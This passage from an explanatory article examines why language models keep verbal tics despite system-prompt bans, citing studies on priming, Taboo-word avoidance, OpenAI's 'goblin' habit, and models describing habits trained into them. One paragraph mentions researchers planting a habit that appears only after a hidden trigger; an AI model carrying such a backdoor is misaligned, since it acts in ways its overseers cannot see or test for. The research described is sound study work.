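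Studies of actual replies find that bans mostly work. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B requests such as describing the Arctic, with and without a ban on mentioning white bears. The model mentioned the concept in 10.0% of replies when it had no instruction about it, and in none when the concept was banned. The researchers excluded replies that named the banned concept from their analyses of bans, which may partly explain the zero, but it isn't clear whether they did the same for the count of mentions.

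After banning a concept, researchers could still detect it in the model's internal activity, and the model's text moved very slightly closer to it in meaning. When they banned self-harm, for instance, the model often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead. But the concept was easier to detect when they told the model to include it than when they banned it, so they found no full white-bear effect.

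*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo, in which players describe a word without using a list of obvious clues. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when it wasn't told what they were, and in 91.2% when the prompt listed them. With the list, gpt-oss-20b avoided them in 97.4% of its descriptions if it could reason before answering and 72.2% if it couldn't. It therefore failed about ten times as often without reasoning, which is another reason not to infer how strong a habit is from how often a model breaks the rule against it.

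Rana's results fall between these. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model's default answer broke the ban, but also in 13% of the cases where it didn't. Priming therefore explains a minority of failures. Rana concludes that in most failures the ban never takes effect in the model's final layers.

These models are all much smaller than the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to those larger models. The goblin post contains weak evidence of priming in a larger model. GPT-5.4 named a goblin as its creature in three of ten answers with the Codex prompt and in none of ten without it. With so few answers, this could easily be chance, and on the favourite-word question the difference was in the opposite direction.

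When a model keeps breaking a rule, a tester can separate the three explanations with a few extra runs:

- If the habit is strong, the behaviour should be very common once the line is gone.
- If the model obeys system prompts poorly, it should also break an arbitrary rule, such as a ban on "however". The comparison is fairest if the model normally uses both words about equally often.
- If the rule brings the behaviour to mind, the behaviour should become rarer when the tester deletes the line, or replaces it with a description of the desired style that doesn't name the forbidden phrase.

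More than one of these can be true. A model might have a strong habit of saying "You're absolutely right" and also follow Claude Code's rule against it poorly.

### Finding the stage of training

None of these comparisons can show which stage of training produced a habit, because all three conditions use the same finished model. A phrase that appears with no prompt could come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

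Outsiders can also compare an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with its base version from before post-training, if the developer has released that too. Both versions need the same task, which can't be an ordinary chat request, because a base model may not recognise it as one. Juzek and Ward had both versions of a small Llama model complete half-finished abstracts, which avoids this problem.

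If the base model has the habit at the same rate, it likely comes from pretraining. If only the finished model has it, post-training is responsible, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cause was fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning. To test that, the developer would have to release a version of the model from between those two stages. Wu and colleagues reviewed the research up to October 2026 and still describe training on people's preferences as a plausible contributor to overused vocabulary, though the mechanism is unsettled.

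Only the developer of a closed model can examine how it was trained. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins included an audit showing that the Nerdy reward usually scored replies with creature words higher than replies without them. The company also tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt. Repeating a with-and-without comparison during training can therefore show when a habit spreads beyond the setting in which the developer rewarded it.

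OpenAI then searched the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It thinks replies from earlier reinforcement learning had ended up in this data and strengthened the habit. A search like this needs judgement, because a word can be in the data for good reasons. OpenAI found that raccoons and pigeons were part of the tic, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

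Even this evidence is partly circumstantial. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the suspect reward, and count how often each version mentions goblins. That is expensive, and OpenAI doesn't report doing it. OpenAI did remove the reward and filter creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun by then.

### Planting a habit on purpose

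Researchers can check a method of detecting habits by training a known habit into a model and seeing whether the method finds it. The goblin habit is simple to imitate. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers had a small Qwen model answer 10,000 ordinary requests under a system prompt that made it a nerdy, playful mentor and told it always to include a goblin. They kept only the replies that included one, as training data for instilling the habit. A model trained on such data would be a good way to check the three-way comparison, since the tester would already know the right answer.

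Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, used the easier method of asking the model. They trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which it always took the riskier option, without using words such as "risk" in the training examples. When asked for one word to describe its attitude to risk, the model answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A version trained to be careful always answered "cautious", while ordinary GPT-4o most often answered "balanced".

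So the models could describe a habit that nobody had described to them. But the researchers asked about risk specifically, which is an easier question for a model than being asked to list its oddities. The risk-seeking model also tended to describe other people as risk-seeking, so its reports were somewhat indiscriminate. And when Betley and colleagues planted a habit that appeared only after a certain trigger, models could sometimes report that they had such a habit but couldn't give an example of the trigger.

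Verbal tics may be harder for a model to report than consistent preferences, and the system prompt can influence its answer when it is asked about its own habits. If the system prompt has a rule against "genuinely", Claude can infer that it overuses the word, just as a human reader would. It is better to ask through the API with no system prompt, and then count how often the word appears in the model's ordinary replies.
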